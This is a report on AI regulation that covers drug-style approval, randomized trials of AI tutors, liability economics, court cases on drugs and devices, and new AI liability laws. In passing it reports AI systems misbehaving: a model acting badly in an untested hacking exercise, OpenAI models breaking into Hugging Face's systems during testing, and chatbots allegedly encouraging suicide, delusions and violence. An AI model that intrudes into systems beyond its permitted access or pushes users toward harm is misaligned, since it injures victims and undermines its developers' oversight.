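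Comparing a new model with older ones still matters, because people may use the new model in place of an older one rather than alongside it. If criminals simply switched from the old model to the new one, general release would cause no additional harm, and the net-benefit standard would allow it too.

The net-benefit standard does best here partly because the example gives all the figures, which nobody knows before a real release. A product can also meet the standard while helping one group at another's expense, such as a hiring program that saves employers money but wrongly rejects good applicants.

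### The case for testing benefits

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) makes a detailed case for requiring evidence of benefits. The institute, a research group often critical of large technology companies, brought together experts on medicines and AI to discuss what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. It argues that policymakers have concentrated on what AI might do wrong and have largely taken its benefits for granted. Since every AI system carries some risk, a regulator has to judge whether the benefits justify that risk, which requires evidence of those benefits.

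The tests that AI developers usually run do not provide evidence of a product's benefits. In red teaming, for example, testers try to make a model misbehave, which may reveal a weakness but not whether the product does its job. Under an efficacy requirement, the developer would have to say what problem the product solves and then show that it solves it. The FDA and drug companies agree in advance on an endpoint, the outcome that will count as success. An AI regulator could agree on an endpoint with the developer for each use, so a medical program and a hiring program would face different tests.

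The institute's other main argument is that such a rule produces knowledge. A company has little reason to pay for a rigorous test of its own product, because a bad result would cost it sales and a good one might also help its competitors. The institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The FDA's review of older drugs supports this, as it found nearly a third of them ineffective. Since 2007 the FDA has also had to publish the analysis behind its approvals, which lets doctors and researchers check its reasoning.

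A regulator has the most influence before a product goes on sale, when the company cannot earn anything from it without permission. Afterward the regulator may have to rely on fines, which large technology companies can treat as a normal business expense.

But the institute does not endorse a new agency, and it calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It thinks efficacy tests suit particular applications much better than the general-purpose models they are built on. A program that screens job applicants has a definite task, so researchers can check whether it picks people who do the job well. They can also check how it treats applicants, whose interests may differ from the employer's. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. The institute would at least require the model's developer to document how it was built, including the training data, so that others can properly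 test the applications that rely on it.

### Where drug-style approval fits AI badly

Daniel Carpenter, who led two of the studies of FDA deadlines, has also looked at whether approval could work for frontier models. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval as a regulator's combined power to make a company run tests and to use the results to decide whether the company can go ahead. Companies test more carefully when a bad result can stop a sale, and they have a reason to behave well toward a regulator that will also judge their next product.

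Requiring evidence of benefit before release works for drugs partly because a drug is a single, stable product, so researchers can combine results from thousands of patients. A frontier model can become more dangerous after its tests if a customer trains it further or connects it to new tools. The regulator would soon have far too much to review if every change needed approval, but if no changes were reviewed, the model in use might differ greatly from the one the regulator approved.

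A model can also be dangerous before its release because someone could steal its weights, whereas a failed drug usually goes unused. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for some development work, such as large training runs.

Unknown kinds of harm are an even harder problem. FDA reviewers know that many drugs damage the liver, and they can measure the damage and estimate how often it will happen. With AI, experts may recognize a danger but be unable to calculate its probability, or they may not think of it at all. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not consider a severe enough fall in house prices. Anthropic had a similar problem with Mythos 5, whose tests did not include the kind of hacking exercise in which the model later misbehaved.

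Drugs mostly harm only the people who take them, but criminals could use a model released in a country with weak rules to attack computers anywhere. AI regulators therefore depend more on other countries' rules than drug regulators do. AI regulators would also need to check whether developers had done the required tests. Even drug regulators struggle with this. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study them further.

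Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the shortage of well-defined, measurable risks the two greatest obstacles to requiring approval for AI models, but they do not rule it out. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers over products already on sale, and the later approval system relied on decades of progress in pharmacology and statistics. AI regulators could likewise start with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, and use the results to develop standard tests. Drug regulators learned to use surrogate endpoints such as tumor shrinkage, and AI regulators would need early warning signs that predict serious harm equally well. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that, under this gradual approach, a catastrophe could happen before regulators have learned enough to prevent it.

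One of their conditions is easier to meet. They suggest that approval works better in an industry with few companies, and only about five develop frontier models in the United States.

### The objections of 2026

Hassett's remark drew quick criticism. Lyons (2026) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that a safety certificate would give people false confidence because a language model, unlike a drug with fixed chemical properties, can respond to a nearly endless range of requests. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a newsletter article from Out of Control, adds that AI models don't have specific uses as pills do.

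An AI regulator could require evidence only for the benefits a developer claims, just as the FDA approves a drug only for particular uses. A company that sold a model as a math tutor would need evidence that it tutors math well, but would not have to test how well it writes speeches. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can already ask AI companies for evidence to support their advertising. However, a developer could avoid the tests by making only vague claims, as the makers of general-purpose models often do.

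Delay is another common objection. *Out of Control* cites estimates that thousands of Americans died each year because the FDA was slow to approve beta blockers, a group of heart drugs. It warns that delaying a frontier model could do even more harm, because so many industries would use it. Drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models often last only 10 to 15 months. Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, similarly notes that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years.

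Delay matters more for a product with a short life. If a developer replaces a model after a year, a three-month trial takes up a quarter of that time, compared with about 1% for a drug sold for 20 years. But people can keep using the previous model during the trial, so they lose only the improvement. The 10 to 15 years it takes to bring a drug to market are also mostly research and trials, not FDA review.

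The argument about delay also depends on evidence of benefits. Out of Control argues that a safety evaluation must count the benefits people lose while they wait, such as faster diagnosis and stronger cybersecurity. Officials would need to know roughly how large those benefits are to count them. The paper's argument is a good one against an absolute safety standard, but it supports a net-benefit standard.

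Critics also fear that politicians would abuse the power to approve models. Castro argues that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would have been very different if the government could easily have delayed all of the company's frontier models. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) expects an approval agency to punish companies that the government dislikes.

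But Londoño considers the informal system of 2026 worse in some ways than formal approval. Officials had no public standard for what made a model too dangerous when they used export controls against Anthropic's models, and the company had to negotiate privately to get them lifted. Congress could require an approval agency to publish its reasons and let companies appeal. A company can challenge a written decision more easily than an informal request. Londoño still opposes FDA-style approval and wants Congress to set narrower rules for significant risks.

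A requirement to show benefits could give officials even more room for political judgment. Officials might disagree about whether a model that writes campaign speeches benefits society, whereas a test of whether students learn more math is harder to manipulate. Castro and Out of Control also compare AI models to publishing, and the First Amendment generally bars the government from requiring permission to speak. The AI Now Institute therefore suggests that a rule might be safer in court if it applied when a company sells a product rather than when it advertises one.

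Requiring approval would also favor large companies, according to Lyons, because they can afford the tests more easily than startups. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, as California does in its AI safety law. But efficacy tests work best for applications, and startups build many of these, so the exemption would cover many of the products that are easiest to test. Public or charitable funders could pay for some trials instead.

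Castro argues that blocking an American model achieves little if people can download a similar one from abroad. Officials can check whether the two are similar by testing the foreign model. The objection is strong if they have similar abilities, but much weaker if the American model is far more capable.

A rule about release also doesn't restrict how developers use models internally. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted on the website of the advocacy group Encode, warns that extra barriers would lengthen the time companies have advanced models that outside experts cannot examine. A regulator could reduce this problem by giving independent researchers access during the review, but a long trial of benefits would still prolong the developer's head start.

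Lyons would rather rely on companies' self-restraint and lawsuits, and points out that Anthropic limited access to Mythos without a government order. Lawsuits may show which products injure people, but they produce little evidence about which ones work.

### What trials of AI tutors show

Benefits are in one respect easier to test than catastrophic risks, because a catastrophe may be too rare to appear in any trial, while a good product should help many of its users. In education, researchers often measure gains in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' scores vary. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Researchers who randomly assign individual students need only about 230 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. They need more if they assign whole classes, because classmates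 share a teacher and their results are not independent.

Several randomized trials published in 2026 tested AI in education, and their results differ widely. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. In half of the 48 classrooms, teachers used Gemini in some math lessons for eight weeks. They introduced each topic, had students work with Gemini in pairs, and then led a discussion. Math scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with ordinary lessons, although the true gain could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.49. Students who were already good at math gained most. Google ran the trial of its own product, but an outside company wrote and administered the tests.

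A two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools found much less. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied students who practiced math on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI. Almost every student tried the tutor, but a typical student messaged it in only 17% of the practice sessions in which they made a mistake. The comparison group also used other math software, so the trial was a harder test than a comparison with students who got no extra help.

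Khan's *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* emphasizes a higher figure from the same trial, 0.14. This estimates the effect on students who participated actively for a full year, while the lower figures cover everyone assigned to the program, including those who left it. Both are legitimate, but a school deciding whether to buy the program may care more about the average student it enrolls. If a regulator let companies choose a figure after the trial, most would choose the highest, so the endpoint needs to be fixed in advance.

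Randomized trials of AI teaching tools at universities have found opposite effects. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors design AI tools for their own classes, including practice tutors and simulated clients for students to interview. Scores on supervised exams without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers compared classes, and by 0.32 when they compared individual students. Li and colleagues also cite a randomized university trial by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in which students did worse with AI tutoring built into their courses.

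A regulator would reach a different conclusion about whether AI tutoring works from each of these trials, and a company could choose the setting most likely to produce a good result. The trials do not prove that teachers caused the different results, because the students, subjects and software also varied. But *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes from a math practice experiment that the value of AI tutoring depends on how the lesson helps students learn from mistakes, and Google and Fab AI describe the teachers' work as essential to the gains in Sierra Leone.

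It would therefore make little sense to require developers to prove that a whole frontier model is beneficial before releasing it. Requiring evidence for specific claims is more practical. This evidence could be summarized in something like a drug label, which explains who should use a product and how. A school could then learn that an AI tutor had raised scores in lessons led by trained teachers but had not been tested for homework.

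Some of this evidence could be ready before a general release. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors for the GRE, a graduate school admission exam, and found equivalent gains. The researchers added new AI tutors as they became available, without restarting the study for each one. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro during the trial. The result shows what a class might gain from a product that keeps improving, but it does not measure the benefit of either version separately.

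Other evidence requires ordinary use. A short test with attentive volunteers might not have shown how rarely the students in Tennessee would ask Khanmigo for help. A staged release could provide some of this evidence without delaying access for the first users. Li and colleagues randomly chose which classes would use AI immediately and which would wait at least one term. If more schools apply for early access than a developer can accept, the developer could choose among them by lottery and compare the schools that have the model with those still waiting for it. The comparison would last long enough to measure exam results, but not the effects on children of using AI throughout their years at school.

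## How liability changes the decision to test and release

Liability gives a firm a reason to test its product, but the firm pays for the tests and may receive only part of a good product's benefits. It may therefore give up on some products too easily and release others too soon.

### Charging the firm for a bad product

In the two-period example, the firm earns 6 in each period of sale. Without rules, it releases every product untested and withdraws none. Under strict liability, it must pay a charge, L, for each period in which a bad product is on sale.

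A charge of 36, the full harm that a bad product does to everyone else in one period, makes the firm too cautious because it bears all of the harm but collects only part of the benefit. If the product is bad, the firm loses 30 in that period, the same as society, and withdraws the product once it learns the truth. If the product is good, the firm earns 12 over two periods, while society gains 20. Releasing at once is therefore worth 42q − 30 to the firm, where q is the probability that the product is good. The firm breaks even when q is 0.71, while society breaks even at 0.60.

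A charge of 24 brings the break-even point back to 0.60. The firm now gains 6 in a period with a good product and loses 18 in a period with a bad one, and both figures are 60% of society's. The same charge also aligns the firm's withdrawal decision with society's. If the first period of sales left some doubt about the product, both would want to withdraw it whenever q was below 0.75. With a charge of 36, the firm would withdraw it whenever q was below 0.83.

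The firm still tests in too few cases, because it has only 60% of society's stake in the result but pays the whole cost of the test. With a charge of 24, testing first is worth 14.4q − 4.6 to the firm. The firm tests when q is between 0.32 and 0.86, while society would benefit from testing between 0.29 and 0.88.

| Charge per period | Tests if q is at least | Releases without a test if q is above | Withdraws after one period if q is below |
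|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never tests | 0 | Never withdraws |
| 24 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 36 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Best for society | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Henry and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Whenever a good product also benefits people other than the firm, a charge that leads to the right withdrawal decision makes the firm abandon doubtful products too early and release promising ones too early. The best charge is more than the firm's profit from the product but less than the full harm to others.

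The best charge also depends on how promising the product looked at the start. In the example, the firm would test a product with q = 0.30 at a charge of 20 but abandon it at 24. A charge of 28 would lead the firm to test a product with q = 0.87, which it would otherwise release untested, so no single charge would get both products tested.

These mistakes are small when a test costs only 1. If it costs 5, society should test products with q between 0.46 and 0.73, but a firm that faces a charge of 24 does almost no testing. It abandons nearly every product with q below 0.60 and releases nearly every product above that. Liability alone is a poor way to get firms to run expensive trials. If a government subsidy covered 40% of the cost of each test, the firm's choices would be exactly the best ones for society. Henry and colleagues agree that subsidies could solve the problem in principle, but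 somebody has to finance them, and firms would need a reason to report the value and cost of their inventions honestly.

In practice, a firm often expects to pay much less than the harm it causes, because many victims don't sue or can't prove what injured them. If victims recover only a third of their losses, the expected charge falls from 36 to 12, and the firm releases products untested whenever q is above 0.63.

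Real liability for medicines is also less strict than in the example. Patients who sue a drug company usually argue that it failed to warn them of a risk, and the company is liable only if it knew or should have known of it. British companies can defend themselves by showing that scientists could not have discovered the defect at the time. Henry and colleagues cite a 2015 study that found no documented British court case in which a drug company had paid a settlement. Such rules give a firm little reason to hold back a product over dangers nobody has yet identified.

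### When the firm cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it owns, however much harm it does. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes people and firms that are "judgment proof", meaning they can't pay in full what a court orders. Someone with $30,000 would lose the same amount for causing $100,000 of harm as for causing $30,000.

Suppose a company can earn $12 million from a product that has no other benefits and a 1% chance of causing a $2 billion disaster. A precaution costing $5 million would halve that chance. Even with the precaution, the expected harm is $10 million and the total cost is $15 million, so the company should not release the product. Its actual decision depends on its assets and the type of liability.

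| Company's assets | Under strict liability | Under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Releases without the precaution | Releases without the precaution |
| $600 million | Releases without the precaution | Releases with the precaution |
| $2 billion | Does not release | Releases with the precaution |

The poorest company expects to lose only $1 million (1% of $100 million), so it does not take the $5 million precaution under either rule. For the company with $600 million, the precaution lowers the expected payment under strict liability from $6 million to $3 million, which saves less than the precaution costs. Under negligence, the same precaution removes the liability and saves the full $6 million. Shavell shows that negligence can therefore lead a firm to take proper care even when it could not pay for the whole disaster.

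But negligence never stops the release in this example, because a careful company doesn't pay for harm that its precautions don't prevent. Only strict liability stops it, and only if the company is rich enough to pay. The advantage of negligence also depends on Shavell's assumption that precautions take effort but not money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) finds that strict liability leads to more care when precautions cost money. One reason is that a disaster that bankrupts the firm would take that money anyway, so spending it on safety costs the owners less.

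Insurance could cover losses that a company lacks the assets to pay, but such a company has little reason to buy it. In the example, full coverage without the precaution would cost at least $20 million, and $19 million of that would cover losses the company could not pay itself. Governments can require insurance, as most American states do for car owners. An insurer that can check for the precaution would charge $10 million with it and $20 million without it. Either way, the company would have to pay the true cost of its product and would drop it.

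Compulsory insurance can make matters worse if the insurer can't observe how careful the company is, because a fully insured company loses no money when it causes harm. An insurer may easily confirm that a factory has sprinklers, but will find it much harder to judge how well the factory trains its staff. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently because officials feared it would make the insured less careful.

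Another remedy is to let only companies with enough assets sell risky products. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this can exclude companies whose activities are worthwhile. For instance, a chemical plant might have a small chance of causing several million dollars of damage, with an expected loss of only $100,000. A small company willing to pay $100,000 ought to be able to run the plant, but a rule requiring $2 million in assets would prevent it from doing so.

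Courts can also make a parent company pay for its subsidiary, and prosecutors can threaten managers with prison. Safety regulation can require the $5 million precaution directly, whatever the company's assets. But a company that complies still doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so such regulation would not stop it from releasing the product. These limits matter for AI developers too, since a single catastrophe could cost more than a company is worth.

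### Lawsuits over approved products

When someone sues over a product that a regulator has approved, a jury judges a risk that experts may have already considered. In its two cases on drugs and devices, the Supreme Court considered whether approval should prevent such lawsuits.

In 2000 Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic with a migraine. A physician assistant injected the nausea drug Phenergan directly into her arm with a syringe, a method called IV push. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. A drip would have been much safer. A Vermont jury found that Wyeth, the drug's maker, had not warned doctors clearly enough about IV push. It awarded her $7.4 million, which the court reduced because she had already settled with the clinic. Wyeth argued that the FDA's approval of its label blocked her claim, but the U.S. Supreme Court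 rejected that argument by six votes to three in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009).

The majority held that a drug's maker, not the FDA, is primarily responsible for its label. An FDA rule lets companies strengthen a warning before the agency approves the change, and Wyeth had no clear evidence that the agency would have rejected a stronger warning. At least 20 patients had already undergone amputations after Phenergan injections. Congress had barred some state claims over medical devices in 1976 but had never done the same for drugs.

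The majority also thought lawsuits were useful. The FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and the companies knew more about their own products than the agency did. Lawsuits could uncover dangers the agency had missed, and the prospect of compensation gave injured patients a reason to come forward.

Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that the real question was whether the FDA or a jury should decide if a drug is safe. The FDA had discussed IV push with Wyeth since 1975 and had chosen to keep it as a last resort, with warnings. The physician assistant had ignored at least six of those warnings and given Levine a double dose. Alito thought the verdict overturned a balance of risks and benefits that Congress had asked the FDA to strike. The two sides also disagreed about the facts, since the trial court had found that the FDA paid no more than "passing attention" to the choice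 between IV push and a drip.

The device case began in 1996, when a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The doctor had inflated it to 10 atmospheres, above the label's limit of eight. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the device's approval blocked the lawsuit. The 1976 law bars states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones, and the Court held that the duties a jury enforces count as requirements.

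Full approval covers a device's specific design. The FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application, and the maker can't change anything that affects safety without the agency's permission. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a jury sees the patient a device injured, but not the patients it helped. Jurors, like the officials who approve drugs, may therefore give too much weight to visible injuries.

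Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter, pointed out that Congress had passed the 1976 law to protect patients. A main reason for the law was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to 16 deaths by mid-1975. The law provides no federal compensation, so the ruling left many people injured by approved devices with no remedy. Justice John Paul Stevens voted with the majority because of the law's wording, but found no sign that Congress had thought lawsuits were holding back new devices.

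Patients can still sue despite this protection if the maker broke the FDA's own rules. The protection also does not cover the many devices that reach the market through 510(k) comparisons with older ones.

The opposite results for drugs and devices have more to do with how the two laws are worded than with how dangerous the products are. As policy, blocking lawsuits makes the most sense when a regulator has examined the particular risk and the maker can't reduce it without permission. It makes less sense for risks that emerge after approval, because the maker often learns of them first and may need the threat of a lawsuit to act. Henry and colleagues' model supports blocking lawsuits only when a good product brings large benefits to people other than its maker.

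### Whether liability discourages innovation

Scalia suggested that Congress may have worried that patients would go without new devices if juries could apply the laws of 50 states to every innovation. The evidence is mixed on whether liability has this effect.

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, used data from 1980 to 1984 to compare American manufacturers' expected liability costs with their research spending and the number of new products they introduced. At the sample's average liability costs, liability raised research and development intensity by 15%. If intensity means research spending as a share of sales, a firm that would otherwise have spent 2% of sales would spend 2.3%. Low and moderate liability costs went with more product innovation, while very high costs went with less. The effect was stronger for research on products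 than on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if firms were trying to design safer products.

The two-period example produces a similar pattern. Without liability, the firm tests nothing. With a charge of 24, it tests products over a range of q 0.54 wide. The range shrinks to 0.50 with a charge of 36. With a charge of 100, it shrinks to 0.30, and the firm abandons most products without testing them.

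Two later studies by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found effects in opposite directions. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2018) found that a sharp rise in liability risk in the market for medical implants reduced innovation. Much of the new risk fell on companies that supplied materials. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) found that inventors patented fewer medical devices after states limited the malpractice liability of doctors and hospitals, which suggests that the threat of lawsuits had encouraged innovation.

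The findings differ partly because different people faced the liability. A manufacturer can respond to lawsuits by designing a safer product. A company that sells plastic for implants earns little from each implant, but a patient may sue it over the whole injury, so it has good reason to sell its plastic to other industries instead. Such a supplier is an extreme case of a firm that collects only a small part of a product's benefit. Doctors who fear malpractice claims will pay for devices that help them avoid mistakes. Limiting doctors' liability makes these devices less valuable to them, which gives inventors less reason to develop the devices.

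The amount of liability matters too. Viscusi and Moore's positive result applies to ordinary levels, while suppliers of implant materials faced a sudden increase that was very large relative to their earnings. The quality of the evidence also varies. Firms with unusual new products may both spend more on research and attract more lawsuits, which could make liability look better for innovation than it is. A sudden change in the law or in the risk of lawsuits allows a cleaner comparison, but the results may apply only to the industry where the change happened.

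None of these measures shows whether patients or customers are better off. If liability stops a company from developing a dangerous implant, the number of patents falls but patients benefit. If it leads a company to spend more on research only to defend itself in court, spending rises but the product doesn't improve.

Vaccines are a clear example of how liability can drive useful products off the market. They protect even people who never receive them, so their makers collect only part of the benefit. Henry and colleagues cite evidence that lawsuits led companies to withdraw several vaccines in the 1980s. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several governments promised to protect vaccine makers from legal claims.

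## Liability for AI developers, before and after harm

An injured person who sues an AI developer in the United States mostly relies on rules that courts developed for cars, medicines and careless drivers. These rules provide compensation after an injury. Newer laws let officials act against a developer that hid a danger or broke a safety commitment, even if nobody has been harmed.

### What a claimant must prove

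Suppose a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because her doctors can't see her records. To win compensation from the developer, her family would have to show that the model was defective or the developer was careless, that this caused her death, and that the law compensates such a loss.

To prove a defect, the family would usually have to show that the developer could have chosen a safer design at a reasonable cost. A stricter filter might have blocked the criminal's request, but it might also have blocked security engineers who wanted similar code to test their own defenses. If the family alleged negligence instead, the jury would have to decide what a careful developer would have done. Unlike surgeons, AI developers have few established standards of care, but a developer that broke its own published safety policy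 would struggle to show that it had been careful.

American courts have also often treated software as a service, to which product liability does not apply. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the death of a 14-year-old user proceed against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed that reasoning.

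Causation is probably the hardest part. If the criminal could have got the same code from another model, the developer can argue that the attack would have happened anyway. Courts are also reluctant to hold a company responsible for someone else's deliberate crime unless the company could have foreseen it. Developers' own safety tests may hurt them, because a company that has announced that its model can break into well-protected systems will struggle to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable. But the family must first find out which model the criminal used. The developer may have a record of the conversation if the model ran on its computers, but not if the criminal downloaded an open-weight model.

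The patient's death clearly counts as damage. If the attack also stopped a nearby pharmacy from filling the hospital's prescriptions, the pharmacy probably couldn't recover its lost sales, because American courts rarely compensate strangers for purely financial losses caused by carelessness. Many cyberattacks cause mainly this kind of loss.

One lawsuit already raises the problem of misuse by another person. A woman sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

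### The chatbot cases

In most of the prominent chatbot cases, the injured person was the user, so the claimants don't have to explain a stranger's crime. They also have the conversations, a more detailed record of what happened before an injury than most products leave. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) describes the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died after using ChatGPT. His father believes the chatbot convinced Mathias that someone with his character was bound to suffer, and counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions. A jury would still have to decide whether the conversations caused the death.

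On October 14, 2026, the advocacy organization Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco, including one on behalf of Habib's family. Tech Justice Law (2026) accuses the company of negligence. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the group had already filed a dozen others in California, and the state's courts have combined many of them into a single proceeding. At the start of December, the courts had not yet ruled on whether OpenAI was liable to the families.

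Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day in October, and Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were not. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints cover dangerous medical advice, encouragement of violence and delusions, and the collection of children's data. Iowa brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

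The attorneys general may have an easier task than the families, because under a typical state consumer protection law, a state can seek fines for a misleading claim without proving that the product injured a particular person. But the fines punish the company for what it told customers, so a company can avoid them by promising less.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has made the claimant's task easier. Its new Product Liability Directive, which updates rules from 1985, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026. Liability is strict, but an injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

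Because people harmed by a complicated product may be unable to see how it works, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.

The other provision lets courts presume some of what the claimant would normally have to prove. A court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses to disclose the evidence, if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

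The directive also covers some cases of misuse. If a defect and another person's act together cause an injury, the company remains liable for all of it. For example, a company whose home assistant has a security flaw could owe compensation to someone injured when a hacker exploits the flaw. The claimant must still show that the product was defective, and a model is not necessarily defective just because a determined criminal managed to misuse it.

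Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not for purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity, although a company that builds it into a paid product can be liable for that product.

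If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive itself to sue a private company. Courts there would keep applying the national version of the 1985 rules, interpreting them as far as possible in line with the new ones. The new rules cover only products that go on the market after December 9. GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September, so a claim over its original version would fall under the old rules even in a country that meets the deadline.

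The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The directive would have helped people suing under national negligence rules, through its own provisions on disclosure and causation. Negligence rules can cover losses that product liability leaves out, such as those of a job applicant whom an AI system unfairly rejected.

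The hacking incidents of 2026 revived the idea of an AI liability law. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the Product Liability Directive would not have applied, both because the victim was a company and because the models were still in testing. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law in an October debate in the European Parliament, and that the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. The AI Act lets officials fine a developer, but a fine does not compensate the company whose systems the model entered. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei also discusses how hard it is to divide responsibility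 between the companies that build a model and those that use it in their products.

### Enforcing a duty before harm

Under preventive liability, the official who sues, usually the attorney general, has to prove that a developer broke a duty, but not that the breach hurt anyone. The court can then fine the developer or issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it.

California came close to adopting a strong form of developer liability in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing them. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction before any harm occurred. Violations that caused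 actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that its rules applied whether or not a model was used in a risky setting.

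SB 53, which California passed a year later, requires large developers to follow their own frameworks but has no general ban on unreasonable risk. It also penalizes false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though a developer is not liable for a mistaken statement made reasonably and in good faith.

| Law or draft | What it punishes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Missing precautions and unreasonable risk | Vetoed in 2024 |
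| California's SB 53 | False statements, missing reports and breaches of the developer's own framework | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same as SB 53 | Enacted |
| US Senate draft | Failure to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks | No text published by mid-September 2026 |

A duty to tell the truth is the easiest to enforce, because a court can compare what a company wrote with what it did. A court enforcing a ban on unreasonable risk would have to decide how likely a catastrophe was and how much risk the model's benefits could justify. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls the three states' disclosure laws the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

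A developer can comply with a disclosure law and still release a dangerous model, if it describes the danger accurately and has not promised anything stricter. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, identifies the level of detail in safety frameworks as one of the main choices facing California. It would be very hard to show that a company had broken a promise to test for "relevant risks using appropriate methods".

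The fines are also small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, so the maximum fine of $1 million for a violation of SB 53 equals about 16 minutes of sales. If a promised precaution costs $5 million, a company that cares only about money would rather pay the fine, unless it expects to be fined for several violations. New York's legislature first set the RAISE Act's maximum fines at $10 million and $30 million, ten times the final amounts. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be about $1 billion for Anthropic if its sales continued at the same rate. An injunction can be more powerful than any of these fines because the company can't pay to ignore it.

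The Senate draft would go further than the state laws by creating a duty of care. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Stan. This duty would apply regardless of what a company had promised. It is vague, and its effect would depend largely on whether the final text specifies which precautions are enough and who can sue. Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz are negotiating the draft with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

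In November 2026 four private organizations, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under an existing law, California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful and unfair business practices. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks an injunction instead of damages. It alleges that the companies cannot reliably control their models, and cites their own warnings about catastrophe as evidence.

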